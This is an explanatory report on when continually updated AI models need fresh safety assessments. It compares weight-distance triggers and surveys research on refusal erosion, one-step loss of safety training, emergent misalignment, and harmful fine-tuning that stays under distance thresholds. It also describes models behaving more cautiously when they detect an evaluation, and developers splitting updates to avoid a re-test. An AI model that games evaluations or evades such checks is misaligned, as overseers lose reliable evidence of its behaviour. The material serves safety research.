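# When to re-test an AI model whose weights change after deployment

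## Models that keep changing after release, and what a re-evaluation trigger does

A re-evaluation trigger is a rule for when an AI model that has changed since its last safety assessment must be fully reassessed. The rule specifies a quantity to measure and a threshold for it. Developers and government institutes assess one fixed version of a model, usually shortly before release. If the model keeps changing while people use it, the results gradually stop applying to the version in use, but repeating the full assessment after every small change is impractical.

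A re-evaluation trigger could be based on at least five measures: how far the model's weights have moved since the assessment, how much computation went into changing them, how scores on a small repeated test have changed, how much time has passed, and whether the model shows signs of new capabilities. These measures differ considerably in the resources they require and in what they miss.

### Weights, and the usual order of testing and release

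A model's weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A neural network consists of units loosely modelled on neurons, and the weight on each connection controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them bit by bit until the network responds usefully. This adjustment normally stops once the developer releases the model, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change its weights.

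Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes a life cycle of train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out how much depends on freezing the weights. A government institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model. The report is informative because the released weights are the same ones the institute tested. The developer still updates the model by collecting feedback, training a new version, testing it and swapping it in, but the model never learns while it is serving users.

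The assessment is a large undertaking. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) lists single-turn benchmarks, long conversations, tests of the model as an agent that uses tools, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Evaluators apply these to the release candidate and to variants of it, such as versions without training to refuse harmful requests. The evaluated snapshot is the exact set of weights that last went through all these tests, and a full re-evaluation repeats them all.

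A model that keeps learning during use begins to differ from the evaluated snapshot at its first update. Updates can change its safety behaviour too, because developers train refusals into the same weights that later learning alters. Barez notes that no barrier separates the weights that hold safety behaviour from those that hold skills. Updates can also make safeguards outside the model less reliable. Developers calibrate input filters, output filters and monitors of the model's written reasoning on the released version, so a monitor may raise alarms over inputs that the model has since learned to handle, or miss failures that appeared later, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out.

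Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, observes that provisions in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 identify models by the computing power used to train them. That becomes a less reliable proxy for a model's abilities if the model gains new ones later. An audit before sale can establish how much a model helps with a biological weapon when it is tested, but it cannot cover what the model learns after the audit in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory.

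### Learning in context, in memory and in the weights

Some AI systems adapt after release without changing their weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort the mechanisms of adaptation into three levels by where the adaptation is stored. In CL1, information accumulates in the context window, the text available to the model during a session, and disappears when the session ends. In CL2, the system writes to an external store, such as a chatbot's memory feature or a file of notes, and reads from it in later sessions. In CL3, experience after release changes the system's parameters, so the effect persists without the system having to look anything up.

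A system has an internal state z<sub>s,t</sub> after turn t of session s, and its output to an input x is drawn from the distribution p(· | z<sub>s,t</sub>, x). A frozen system's state stays at its starting value. A learning system can give different answers to the same question at different times, whichever part of its state has changed. Researchers have documented refusals that weaken over a long context while the weights stay fixed. A trigger that monitors only weights will miss such a change, however low its threshold.

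The third level still needs its own rule because its effects are the hardest to inspect and undo. An operator can delete a harmful document from an external store, but Barez writes that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The operator can restore an earlier copy of the model, but this also discards everything useful the model has learned since that copy was saved. From here on, "continual learning" refers only to third-level changes to the model's weights.

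Some update methods are hard to classify as changing or not changing a model's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. Two of them rewrite a prompt or a playbook of written instructions and leave the weights unchanged. Four retrain all the weights and carry the result forward from one stage to the next. One, called Cartridges, keeps the original weights and attaches a small trained component for each stage. The last, In-place TTT, changes weights while the model processes an input and resets them before the next one. These changes happen after release but don't accumulate, so a comparison with the evaluated snapshot at the start of any input shows no difference.

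The definition Pacchiardi and colleagues use also leaves out one-off fine-tuning (a short round of further training) and new versions from the developer, because neither continuously adapts the model to experience. There is no reason to exclude them from a re-testing rule, so any change to the weights of a model already in use counts as an update, whether it happens twice a year or every few hours.

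### Who changes weights after release

The large laboratories update their models through announced releases. One issue of the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026), from the end of September, covered Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI. By 10 November Anthropic had added Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026). The releases come quickly, but each has a name and a date, which gives evaluators an obvious time to ask whether the old assessment still holds.

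Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. A month later, Barez judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most capable models, and added that outsiders know very little about how often developers change the models they serve. Narrower products already change faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, retrains its coding model on user feedback and can ship new weights as often as every five hours.

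Research methods go further and give the model a part in its own updates. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" method that Google Research published in October 2026. The model stops taking input for a while, moves what it picked up during use into long-term weights, and then trains on examples it generated itself. People set the training rules, and Google has not said that any product uses the method.

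In the most radical case, a few weeks later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a Python workspace that blocked standard training tools. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. A nine-billion-weight model from the same family, given the same instructions, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

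The preprint's result is weaker than the title suggests. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication or peer review, and noted that five of the eight reported sessions ended with the edit withdrawn. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains do not accumulate. The result still matters for re-testing because the sessions behind the largest gains took a few hours on a single graphics processor, so a developer who looks for changes only on the training cluster could miss one like this.

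### CodeBot and the proposal of drift bounds

Barez uses a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how an assessment goes out of date. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to generate malware and explains why, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and includes warnings, and writes secure code by default, so it passes. Over the six months after release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

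Some users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. Updates from those conversations give CodeBot more knowledge of exploitation than it had when the evaluators tested it, which Barez calls capability drift. Other users object when CodeBot refuses, saying they are security professionals. Many of them are, or are merely annoyed developers. If the updates reward user satisfaction, CodeBot picks up the statistical pattern that users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less, a change known as refusal erosion.

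Capabilities and propensities need separate tests. A capability is what a model can do when someone pushes it to do its best, and a propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use. A CodeBot that now refuses less often may know no more about exploits than before, but share what it knows more readily. Barez adds that the model may learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. Repeating the old tests would then give reassuring results that are poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

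All of this can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could exploit it. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine someone who sends a learning system a series of harmless-looking chemistry tutoring requests, each of which slightly changes when it refuses.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and most of the evidence that it is plausible comes from one-off training. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* cites a finding that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a few specific kinds of bad behaviour made it behave badly in much broader settings. They also cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model more inclined to mention goblins. Narrow updates can therefore have wide effects, but these findings don't show how quickly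 small daily updates would produce them. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue only from plausibility that gradual, cumulative learning gives such failures more room.

The first possible response Barez lists is a drift bound. A deployed model would have to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state, and a new evaluation would start automatically if it drifted too far. Barez also lists logging what the model learned, separating stable components from those that learn, and continuous certification, and says none of the four is fully developed. A drift bound is already a basic re-evaluation trigger, but using one requires deciding which distance to measure and where to set the limit.

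### Why nobody can test everything after every update

This and later calculations use an invented model with 70 billion weights. Its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and now updates it once a day on 50 million tokens of user data. Each day's data is 1/300,000 of the original training text, and a year's, 18.25 billion tokens, is about 0.12% of it. This is a light schedule by the standards of live products, since Cursor collects billions of tokens for each cycle.

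Full testing after each update would mean 365 re-evaluations a year for the invented model, which is updated daily, and about 1,750 for a model on a five-hour cycle. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests code as the user types, has run on cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours, according to *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning for deployed systems. It would need 4,400 to 5,800 re-evaluations a year. Expert red-teamers do not work that fast, and more money would not solve the problem. If a full assessment takes four weeks, the invented model will have gone through 28 updates before the report is finished, so its developer would always be reading about old weights.

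Chan concludes that current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard a test after every adaptation step as the ideal and as infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often, the more so if each user has a separate copy. (Their own proposal is to explore in a sandbox, before release, how a system might develop, and to forecast its path afterwards.)

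Another drawback of frequent testing, which both Chan and Barez raise, is that a model that learns from its interactions may also learn from the tests. If the evaluators' questions get into the update data, the model can learn to pass the tests without behaving any better elsewhere. A developer can prevent this direct leak by keeping test traffic out of the training data. But a developer who keeps only the updates that score well is still fitting the model to the test, though more slowly.

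*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) warned that a learning system can pick up undesirable behaviour without anyone noticing if it is rarely evaluated. It recommended continual evaluation, especially for safety-critical uses, while noting that this takes more computing time. That is sound advice for small automatic tests, but somebody has to choose when to run the full assessment.

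### The trigger as a detector

Call the evaluated snapshot θ<sub>0</sub> and the weights after t further updates θ<sub>t</sub>. After each update somebody measures a quantity m<sub>t</sub>, often by comparing θ<sub>t</sub> with θ<sub>0</sub>. The trigger fires at the first update T at which that quantity reaches the threshold τ:

T = min { t : m<sub>t</sub> ≥ τ }

When the trigger fires, a full re-evaluation becomes mandatory. Firing shows that the old assessment is no longer reliable enough, not that the model has become dangerous. The operator decides separately whether to leave the model in service in the meantime, stop further updates, or go back to θ<sub>0</sub>. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend "circuit-breakers" that pause or roll back learning when their forecasting tools can no longer track a system, and a trigger could set off the same response.

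A trigger can raise a false alarm, by firing when the risk has not changed, or miss a change in risk, by never firing in response. If the risk changes at update c and the trigger fires later, at update T, the detection delay is T − c. During that delay, people are using a model that is riskier than its assessment describes. On the invented model's schedule, a delay of 30 updates lasts a month. The delay is harder to define when drift is gradual. CodeBot's refusals weaken a little every week, so no single update marks the change. Someone has to decide beforehand how much weakening matters, for instance the point at which CodeBot would fail a test it once passed, and count the delay from there.

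A lower threshold shortens the delay in detecting a change but produces more false alarms. If a trigger has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, the chance of at least one false alarm over a year of independent daily checks is 1 − 0.99<sup>365</sup>, or about 97%, and the expected number is 3.65. If the risk changes once in that year and the trigger catches it, nearly four out of five full re-evaluations will find nothing new. Holding false alarms to an average of one a year requires a daily rate of about 0.27%. Real checks are not independent, since a quantity that creeps over a threshold tends to stay there, but frequent checks still require a very low false-alarm rate per check.

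### What a good trigger has to do

Measuring how far a model's weights have moved requires access to those weights. The developer has them, along with the training logs and user data, but an outside auditor who can only send questions to the model has to trust the developer's figure. Barez points out that an auditor of a continually learning system would need continuing access to its training data, updates and current weights, which is a different relationship between regulators and developers from a single audit before release.

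A trigger must also be hard to game. Gaming means keeping the measured quantity below its threshold without keeping the risk down. A developer facing an expensive re-test has a motive to do this, and may be able to choose among several measures that sound equivalent. Gaming can also be unintentional. The version of CodeBot that behaves better under formal questioning would keep any measure based on such questioning low.

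The quantity must also track real changes in risk. These can be changes in capability, in propensity, or in the strength of the safeguards, meaning how well refusals, filters and monitors withstand attempts to get round them. This is the hardest of the three tests to meet, because a small change in the measured quantity can accompany a large change in behaviour. The Rio Times describes an experiment by Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT, published on 2 November 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a much smaller model. The smaller model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, but a trigger based on the number of altered weights would barely have registered the edit.

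Pacchiardi and colleagues raise a more general doubt about forecasting that also applies to triggers. Forecasts of a learning system assume that small differences in its state lead to small differences in its behaviour. If learning turns out to be chaotic in the mathematical sense, two nearly identical systems can diverge exponentially, and a low reading today is weak evidence about next month. One diverging pair would prove that chaos occurs, but ruling it out would require a guarantee over every state the system could reach. They treat this as an open empirical question for each system. A trigger that checks at short intervals depends less on the answer than one that checks at long intervals.

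A re-evaluation trigger should be easy to check, hard for the developer to manipulate, and closely tied to risk, but these requirements conflict. A fixed schedule meets the first two but doesn't account for what the model has learned. A full assessment tracks risk better than any simpler substitute, but nobody can run one every day.

### Why the comparison must start from the evaluated snapshot

A trigger that measures change needs a fixed baseline. The previous version is a convenient choice because the developer has it at hand and wants to know whether the latest update broke anything. Cursor makes this comparison before each release. Jackson and colleagues worry that a new version could be worse than "the previous one", so they run tests to rule out significant regressions. This is a sensible way to catch a bad update, but it doesn't work for deciding when to repeat a safety assessment,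 because the baseline changes with every update.

Suppose the threshold is τ and each daily update moves the model by 0.9τ. If the trigger measures distance from the previous day's model, the reading is 0.9τ each day and the trigger never fires. If it measures distance from the evaluated snapshot, two updates in the same direction add up to 1.8τ, and the trigger fires on the second day. Updates do not all point the same way, but the trigger still fires on the second day if each one is at right angles to the total movement so far. The distance then grows with the square root of the number of updates, so the second reading is 0.9τ × √2, or about 1.27τ.

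| Updates since the assessment | Distance from the previous version | Distance from the snapshot, all in one direction | Distance from the snapshot, each at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9τ | 0.9τ | 0.9τ |
| 2 | 0.9τ | 1.8τ | 1.27τ |
| 30 | 0.9τ | 27τ | 4.9τ |
| 365 | 0.9τ | 328.5τ | 17.2τ |

The general statement is the triangle inequality. For any true distance d,

d(θ<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>0</sub>) ≤ d(θ<sub>1</sub>, θ<sub>0</sub>) + d(θ<sub>2</sub>, θ<sub>1</sub>) + … + d(θ<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t−1</sub>)

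A limit of τ on each step therefore guarantees only that the total change after t updates stays below t × τ, which grows with every update. The same is true of test scores. If a developer tolerates a loss of up to one point per update and each update loses 0.9, ten updates lose nine points without triggering a re-test. A moving baseline is also easy to game, since anyone can avoid a re-test by splitting a large change into small updates.

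Published methods can easily end up comparing a model with a recent version of itself instead of the original. In the eight-method comparison on Qwen3-8B, one method, SDFT, protects old knowledge by pulling the model towards its own outputs from the previous stage, so the reference point changes with each stage. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* records R<sub>i,j</sub>, the accuracy after stage i on test set j, with row 0 for the model before any update. Yet its measure of forgetting, backward transfer, averages R<sub>K,k</sub> − R<sub>k,k</sub> over the stages, where K is the last one. This compares the final model with the model just after it learned each task, and doesn't use row 0. A re-testing rule needs the change from the original model, R<sub>t,j</sub> − R<sub>0,j</sub>, which can be calculated from the same table. Research on self-driving has had a similar gap. *ContinualDrive*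 (2026), a benchmark for successive updates to the software that plans a car's path, reports that none of the three earlier driving benchmarks and protocols in its comparison scores updates against the starting version.

The developer must keep the old weights to have a fixed baseline. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other embodied systems, says that learning which changes parameters requires version control and regression testing, and it has each offline update go through validation and a gate before deployment. *Position* instead asks practitioners to treat saved models as evolving rather than versioned artefacts. Developers who do so must still keep the evaluated snapshot unchanged for a trigger to work. Storage is not an obstacle, since the invented model's snapshot takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

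The baseline legitimately moves when a full re-evaluation is complete and the newly tested weights become θ<sub>0</sub>. These must be the weights the evaluators tested, not the ones in service when the report arrives. If a four-week assessment of the invented model begins at update 100, the new baseline is θ<sub>100</sub>, but users are talking to θ<sub>128</sub> by the time it ends, so the trigger's first reading covers 28 updates. If that reading is above the threshold, the model is changing too fast for a four-week assessment, and the developer has to slow the updates or find a quicker assessment.

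## Triggers based on how far the weights have moved

Barez's drift bound requires measuring how far a model has moved from its evaluated snapshot. The simplest way is to compare the model's current weights with the snapshot's, without running the model.

### Three ways to measure the distance

Euclidean distance treats every weight as a coordinate, so a model with 70 billion weights is a point in a space of 70 billion dimensions. The distance is the length of the straight line from the snapshot to the current weights:

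D(θ<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>0</sub>) = √( Σ<sub>i</sub> (θ<sub>t,i</sub> − θ<sub>0,i</sub>)² )

Most weights belong to matrices, and the same quantity for the difference between two matrices is called its Frobenius norm. If every weight in the invented 70-billion-weight model moves by 0.0001, D is 0.0001 × √70,000,000,000, or about 26.5. An edit to 0.016% of the weights, the share that GPT-6 Astra changed in the MIT experiment, gives the same D if each of those 11.2 million weights moves by about 0.008. The same D can therefore result from a small change to every weight or a larger change to one small part of the model.

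Relative distance compares the movement of each layer with that layer's original size. For a layer ℓ with weight matrix W<sub>ℓ</sub>,

r<sub>ℓ</sub> = ‖W<sub>ℓ,t</sub> − W<sub>ℓ,0</sub>‖<sub>F</sub> / ‖W<sub>ℓ,0</sub>‖<sub>F</sub>

Suppose one layer has a norm of 100, another has a norm of 1, and both move by 1. The first has changed by 1% and the second by 100%, but D counts them equally. A developer who instead measures the relative change in each layer needs a rule for combining the results. Using the largest change is more cautious than using the average, because one heavily altered layer barely raises the average when a hundred others are unchanged.

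The share of weights changed is a simple count:

s = (number of weights with |θ<sub>t,i</sub> − θ<sub>0,i</sub>| > ε) / n

Here n is the total number of weights and ε is the tolerance below which a difference counts as no change. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) uses the complement, 1 − s, and calls it sparsity. The share measures how widespread a change is but not how large it is.

All three are quick to compute. Computing D for the invented model takes a subtraction, a squaring and an addition per weight. That is about 210 billion operations, roughly as many as the model uses to produce one or two tokens. Reading the files takes longer than the arithmetic, about a minute to load both 140-gigabyte copies at five gigabytes per second.

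### Displacement and path length

D is a displacement, the straight-line distance between the starting weights and the current weights. Path length is the total length of all the steps between them, which is the sum in the triangle inequality given earlier.

A hundred steps of length d always give a path of 100d. The displacement is also 100d if all the steps point the same way, but 10d if every step is at right angles to all the others, and zero if the steps cancel, as when 50 steps lead out and 50 lead straight back. Writing δ<sub>k</sub> for the k-th step shows why:

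D² = Σ<sub>k</sub> ‖δ<sub>k</sub>‖² + 2 Σ<sub>j<k</sub> δ<sub>j</sub>·δ<sub>k</sub>

The second sum measures how far the steps agree in direction. It vanishes when they are at right angles, which leaves D² = 100d².

Path length also depends on how often somebody saves the weights. Suppose a model takes 100 training steps of length d each day for 30 days, with every step at right angles to all the others. The path is 3,000d when measured step by step, but 300d when measured from one copy per day. The displacement is about 55d in both cases. An auditor therefore needs to know the saving interval to interpret a path length.

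Displacement is a better basis for a re-testing rule than path length, because the risk today depends on today's weights. If the updates have fully cancelled out, the model is the evaluated snapshot again and the old assessment applies in full, but a rule based on path length would still require a re-test. Path length is closer to a count of how much training took place, which a developer can get more easily from the training logs. However, a model that moves far from the snapshot and returns before the next reading shows no displacement, even though people used it in the meantime. Taking a reading after every update solves this with little extra work.

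### Different weights that compute the same function

A large distance doesn't have to mean any change in behaviour. Take two layers that apply one matrix after the other, with nothing in between, so that an input x becomes W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub>x. For any invertible matrix A,

W<sub>2</sub>W<sub>1</sub> = (W<sub>2</sub>A<sup>−1</sup>)(AW<sub>1</sub>)

because A<sup>−1</sup>A cancels in the middle. The network on the right has different weights and gives the same output for every possible input. In the simplest case, A multiplies everything by ten. W<sub>1</sub> becomes ten times larger and W<sub>2</sub> ten times smaller. If both matrices had a norm of 1, the weights have moved by √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9.0, which is more than six times the original norm of the pair. A trigger on D or on relative distance would fire, and a full re-evaluation would find exactly the same model.

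Language models contain pairs like this, such as the value and output matrices in each attention head. Most other layers have a nonlinear function between them, which rules out a general A, but swapping two units along with all their connections still leaves the output unchanged.

Ordinary training seldom causes this kind of false alarm. The training loss is constant along these directions, so plain gradient descent doesn't push the weights along them. The problem arises when an engineer rewrites the weights for another purpose, such as rescaling layers so that they compress better.

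A more common cause of a high reading is learning that changes a lot internally but little that matters for safety, or that restores old behaviour without restoring the old weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes an example of the second kind. The experimenters edited a model's weights to change its behaviour, then fine-tuned the model on other data. Much of the original behaviour came back, but the fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average, and never more than 2%. A distance measured from the unedited model would still have included nearly all of the edit, even though much of its effect had gone.

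### Safety behaviour lost in one gradient step

A small movement can also have a large effect, and this failure is more worrying because the trigger does not fire. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that passes every behavioural test could lose its safety behaviour after a single harmless-looking update. They prepared "fragile" versions of two open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. To compare these with the originals, they trained each version for one gradient step (a single weight update) on 32 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers with no harmful content.

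The tests covered three kinds of behaviour. Jailbreak safety was measured as the share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier labelled safe. Honesty was measured as accuracy on trivia and general-knowledge questions. Privacy was measured by how much the model revealed about fictitious authors whose details it was supposed to have forgotten. The table below shows the results for Llama. Higher scores are better in every row except the last.

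| Test | Original, before | Original, after | Fragile, before | Fragile, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: Aegis2.0 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.929 | 0.543 |
| Safety: AdvBench | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.954 | 0.085 |
| Safety: HarmfulQA | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.427 |
| Honesty: TriviaQA | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.549 | 0.062 |
| Honesty: Natural Questions | 0.490 | 0.488 | 0.469 | 0.134 |
| Privacy: forgotten facts revealed | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

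Before the update, an evaluator would have had little reason to prefer either version. Afterward, the fragile version gave unsafe answers to more than nine in ten AdvBench requests and revealed the facts it was supposed to have forgotten. The Mistral model behaved similarly, with its AdvBench score falling from 0.948 to 0.044.

The effect depended on the training data and the step size. Different Alpaca examples worked almost as well on the Llama model, and examples from Dolly, another instruction collection, worked in most cases. A step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had little effect, and the fragile Llama model still scored 0.923 on AdvBench. The main results used a step size of 10<sup>−4</sup>. At 10<sup>−5</sup>, the researchers couldn't produce a model that passed the tests before the update and failed them afterwards.

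Two theorems support the experiments. The first shows that good behaviour now doesn't imply good behaviour after one gradient step, and that no test based only on inputs and outputs can certify that the model will still behave well after that step, however many questions the tester asks. This holds for any set of forbidden input–output pairs and any update data, under mild technical conditions. The proof again relies on the fact that different weights can produce the same outputs. The matrix A doesn't affect the present output, but it does affect the gradient and therefore what the next update does to the model. A re-evaluation after a rescaling would find nothing wrong, yet the original and rescaled models could respond very differently to further training.

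According to the second theorem, the amount of misbehaviour that can stay hidden until the update has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of spare parameters. One experiment used random sequences in place of harmful content. The number of sequences the researchers could hide in the Llama model and then reveal rose roughly linearly with the number of trainable weights.

These results show that fragile models can exist, but Bakman and colleagues built theirs on purpose and say they don't know whether anything so extreme arises in normal training. They think milder forms might, such as a model that fails after several harmless updates. The fragile models in the experiments also didn't behave exactly like the originals, so a sufficiently thorough test could in principle have told them apart beforehand.

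The theorems concern tests of behaviour, so they don't directly cover a trigger based on the weights, but the experiments still give reason to doubt one. A plain gradient step moves the weights by the step size times the length of the gradient, so at a step size of 10<sup>−4</sup>, even a gradient of length 10 moves them only 0.001. A deliberately built model could have an unusually long gradient, which would make the movement easier to notice. But to catch a change that takes one step, the threshold would have to be about as low as the distance moved in one step of ordinary training, so the trigger would fire after practically every update.

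### Emergent misalignment and low-rank changes

In emergent misalignment, narrow training greatly changes a model's behaviour even though no one has prepared the model to fail. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), the training data in the original experiment were 6,000 ordinary coding requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to open questions unrelated to code. This happened in about 20% of GPT-4o's responses and up to about 50% of GPT-4.1's, but only 4.7% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

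Later work produced the effect with very restricted changes to the weights. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction ΔW = BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. Their shared inner dimension r is the rank. At rank one, the correction to an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it takes 16,384 numbers to specify, compared with 67 million for an unrestricted correction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises 2025 work in which a single correction of this kind, called a rank-one adapter, was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

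Drake and Eberstadt found that more restricted updates did more harm when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. The share of broadly misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Retraining all the weights on the same data gave about 0.3%. They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to encode the narrow skill by itself, so training instead strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already contains, which is easier.

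Their measurements of drift support the same conclusion, though they measured the model's activations (the internal signals it computes for a given input) rather than its weights. On a fixed set of inputs, activations moved about 1.75 times as far under full retraining as at rank 1. Of the two, only the fully retrained version stayed at the noise floor for misalignment. They also tried full retraining with a penalty on distance from the starting weights, and concluded that the damage stayed narrow because of the structure of the update, not how far it moved the weights.

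This ordering doesn't always hold. When the training data were openly harmful medical advice, full retraining of the same model produced about 22% misaligned answers. With insecure code, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions produced about 2% or less at every rank. Neither low-rank updates nor full retraining can therefore be assumed safe.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, independently reproduced the effect by training a rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They also found that such results are fragile. At first, around 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and further bad advice no longer had any effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

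In the same study, Rao and colleagues tested whether a sharp turn in the path of the adapter's weights could warn of misalignment. Earlier work had reported such a turn at the moment misalignment appeared. They compared the weights five steps before and after each point, and saw a turn around step 200 of the first round of bad advice. But it didn't match the rise in misaligned answers, and it didn't recur in later rounds. The direction of movement kept oscillating whether the model was getting better or worse. This is a small study on one model, but it suggests that a sudden change in how the weights move is a poor substitute for testing behaviour.

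### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

The share of weights changed has a weakness as a trigger, because it depends heavily on the training method. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, alters far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined seven reinforcement learning algorithms and ten models and found that only 5% to 30% of the weights changed. These updates still produced substantial gains in task performance and alignment with human preferences.

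*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models of 7 to 70 billion weights, reinforcement learning left 70% to 95% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only about 5% to 15% unchanged. A trigger that requires a re-test once half the weights have changed would fire after supervised fine-tuning but not after reinforcement learning. Cursor updates its coding model by reinforcement learning, so the share of weights changed may be lowest in the products that change fastest.

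An update that changes a small share of the weights can still be complex. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the altered weights were spread across nearly all the matrices and that the updates were almost full-rank. A rank-one adapter, by contrast, can change every entry of a matrix, but only in one pattern. The number of weights changed and the rank of the update are therefore separate measures, and a small value of either doesn't limit D.

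Part of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually run on weights in bfloat16, a two-byte number format with gaps between the values it can represent. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), a weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly half the gap. For a weight of 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so an update of 0.00001 leaves it unchanged. The paper also says that rounding exaggerates the sparsity of reinforcement learning but doesn't cause the underlying tendency.

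Many training systems keep a second, four-byte master copy of the weights, in which these tiny updates accumulate. After six or seven steps of 0.00001 in the same direction, the two-byte weight in the example moves to the next representable value. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained this way, more than 99.4% of the two-byte weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even while the model was learning. The change becomes visible over a longer run; in *Sparsity Curse*, the share of altered weights grew as reinforcement learning went on. A developer who has the master copy can use it to detect movement earlier, but a rule should cover the rounded weights because those are the ones users receive.

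### How well distance tracks the loss of safety

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) directly tested the link between distance and harm. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 500 harmful examples while penalising any movement away from the safe starting weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the percentage of answers to 1,000 new malicious questions that a classifier judged harmful rose from 8% to 73%, while the Euclidean distance from the starting weights went from 0.90 to 0.88.

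For comparison, they trained the model without a penalty on 500 examples of a harmless task, judging whether film reviews are positive or negative. That moved the weights by more than 2. No threshold separates these cases correctly. A threshold below 0.88 flags the harmful model but also the one trained on film reviews, while a threshold above 0.90 misses the harmful model completely.

The experiment was a deliberate stress test with harmful data, which user feedback on a live product won't usually resemble. The penalty is more realistic, because developers use similar ones in good faith to stop a model forgetting what it knows. Lisa, a published defence against harmful fine-tuning, also keeps the weights close to the safe model. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, it reduced the average harmful score on Llama 3.1 8B from 70.7 to 52.5 when a tenth of the training examples were harmful,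 so more than half the answers were still harmful.

Lu and colleagues also confined the training to a single rank-one pattern chosen at random, and the model regained its harmful capabilities in every trial. If only a few special directions led to harm, a random choice should almost always have failed. Near a safe snapshot there are apparently many unsafe models, in many directions, which is why a bare radius guarantees so little. (Some methods try to certify a region around a model by bounding what can happen inside it, which is a stronger claim.)

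The evidence for distance is narrower. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Eight were trained for 50 to 2,000 steps on reversed safety preferences, which taught the model to prefer the harmful answer in each pair. Models with these adapters complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for adapters trained on good answers. Ranking the eight by the Frobenius norm of their weight change gave almost the same order as ranking them by harmful compliance, with a rank correlation of about 0.99, where 1 means identical order.

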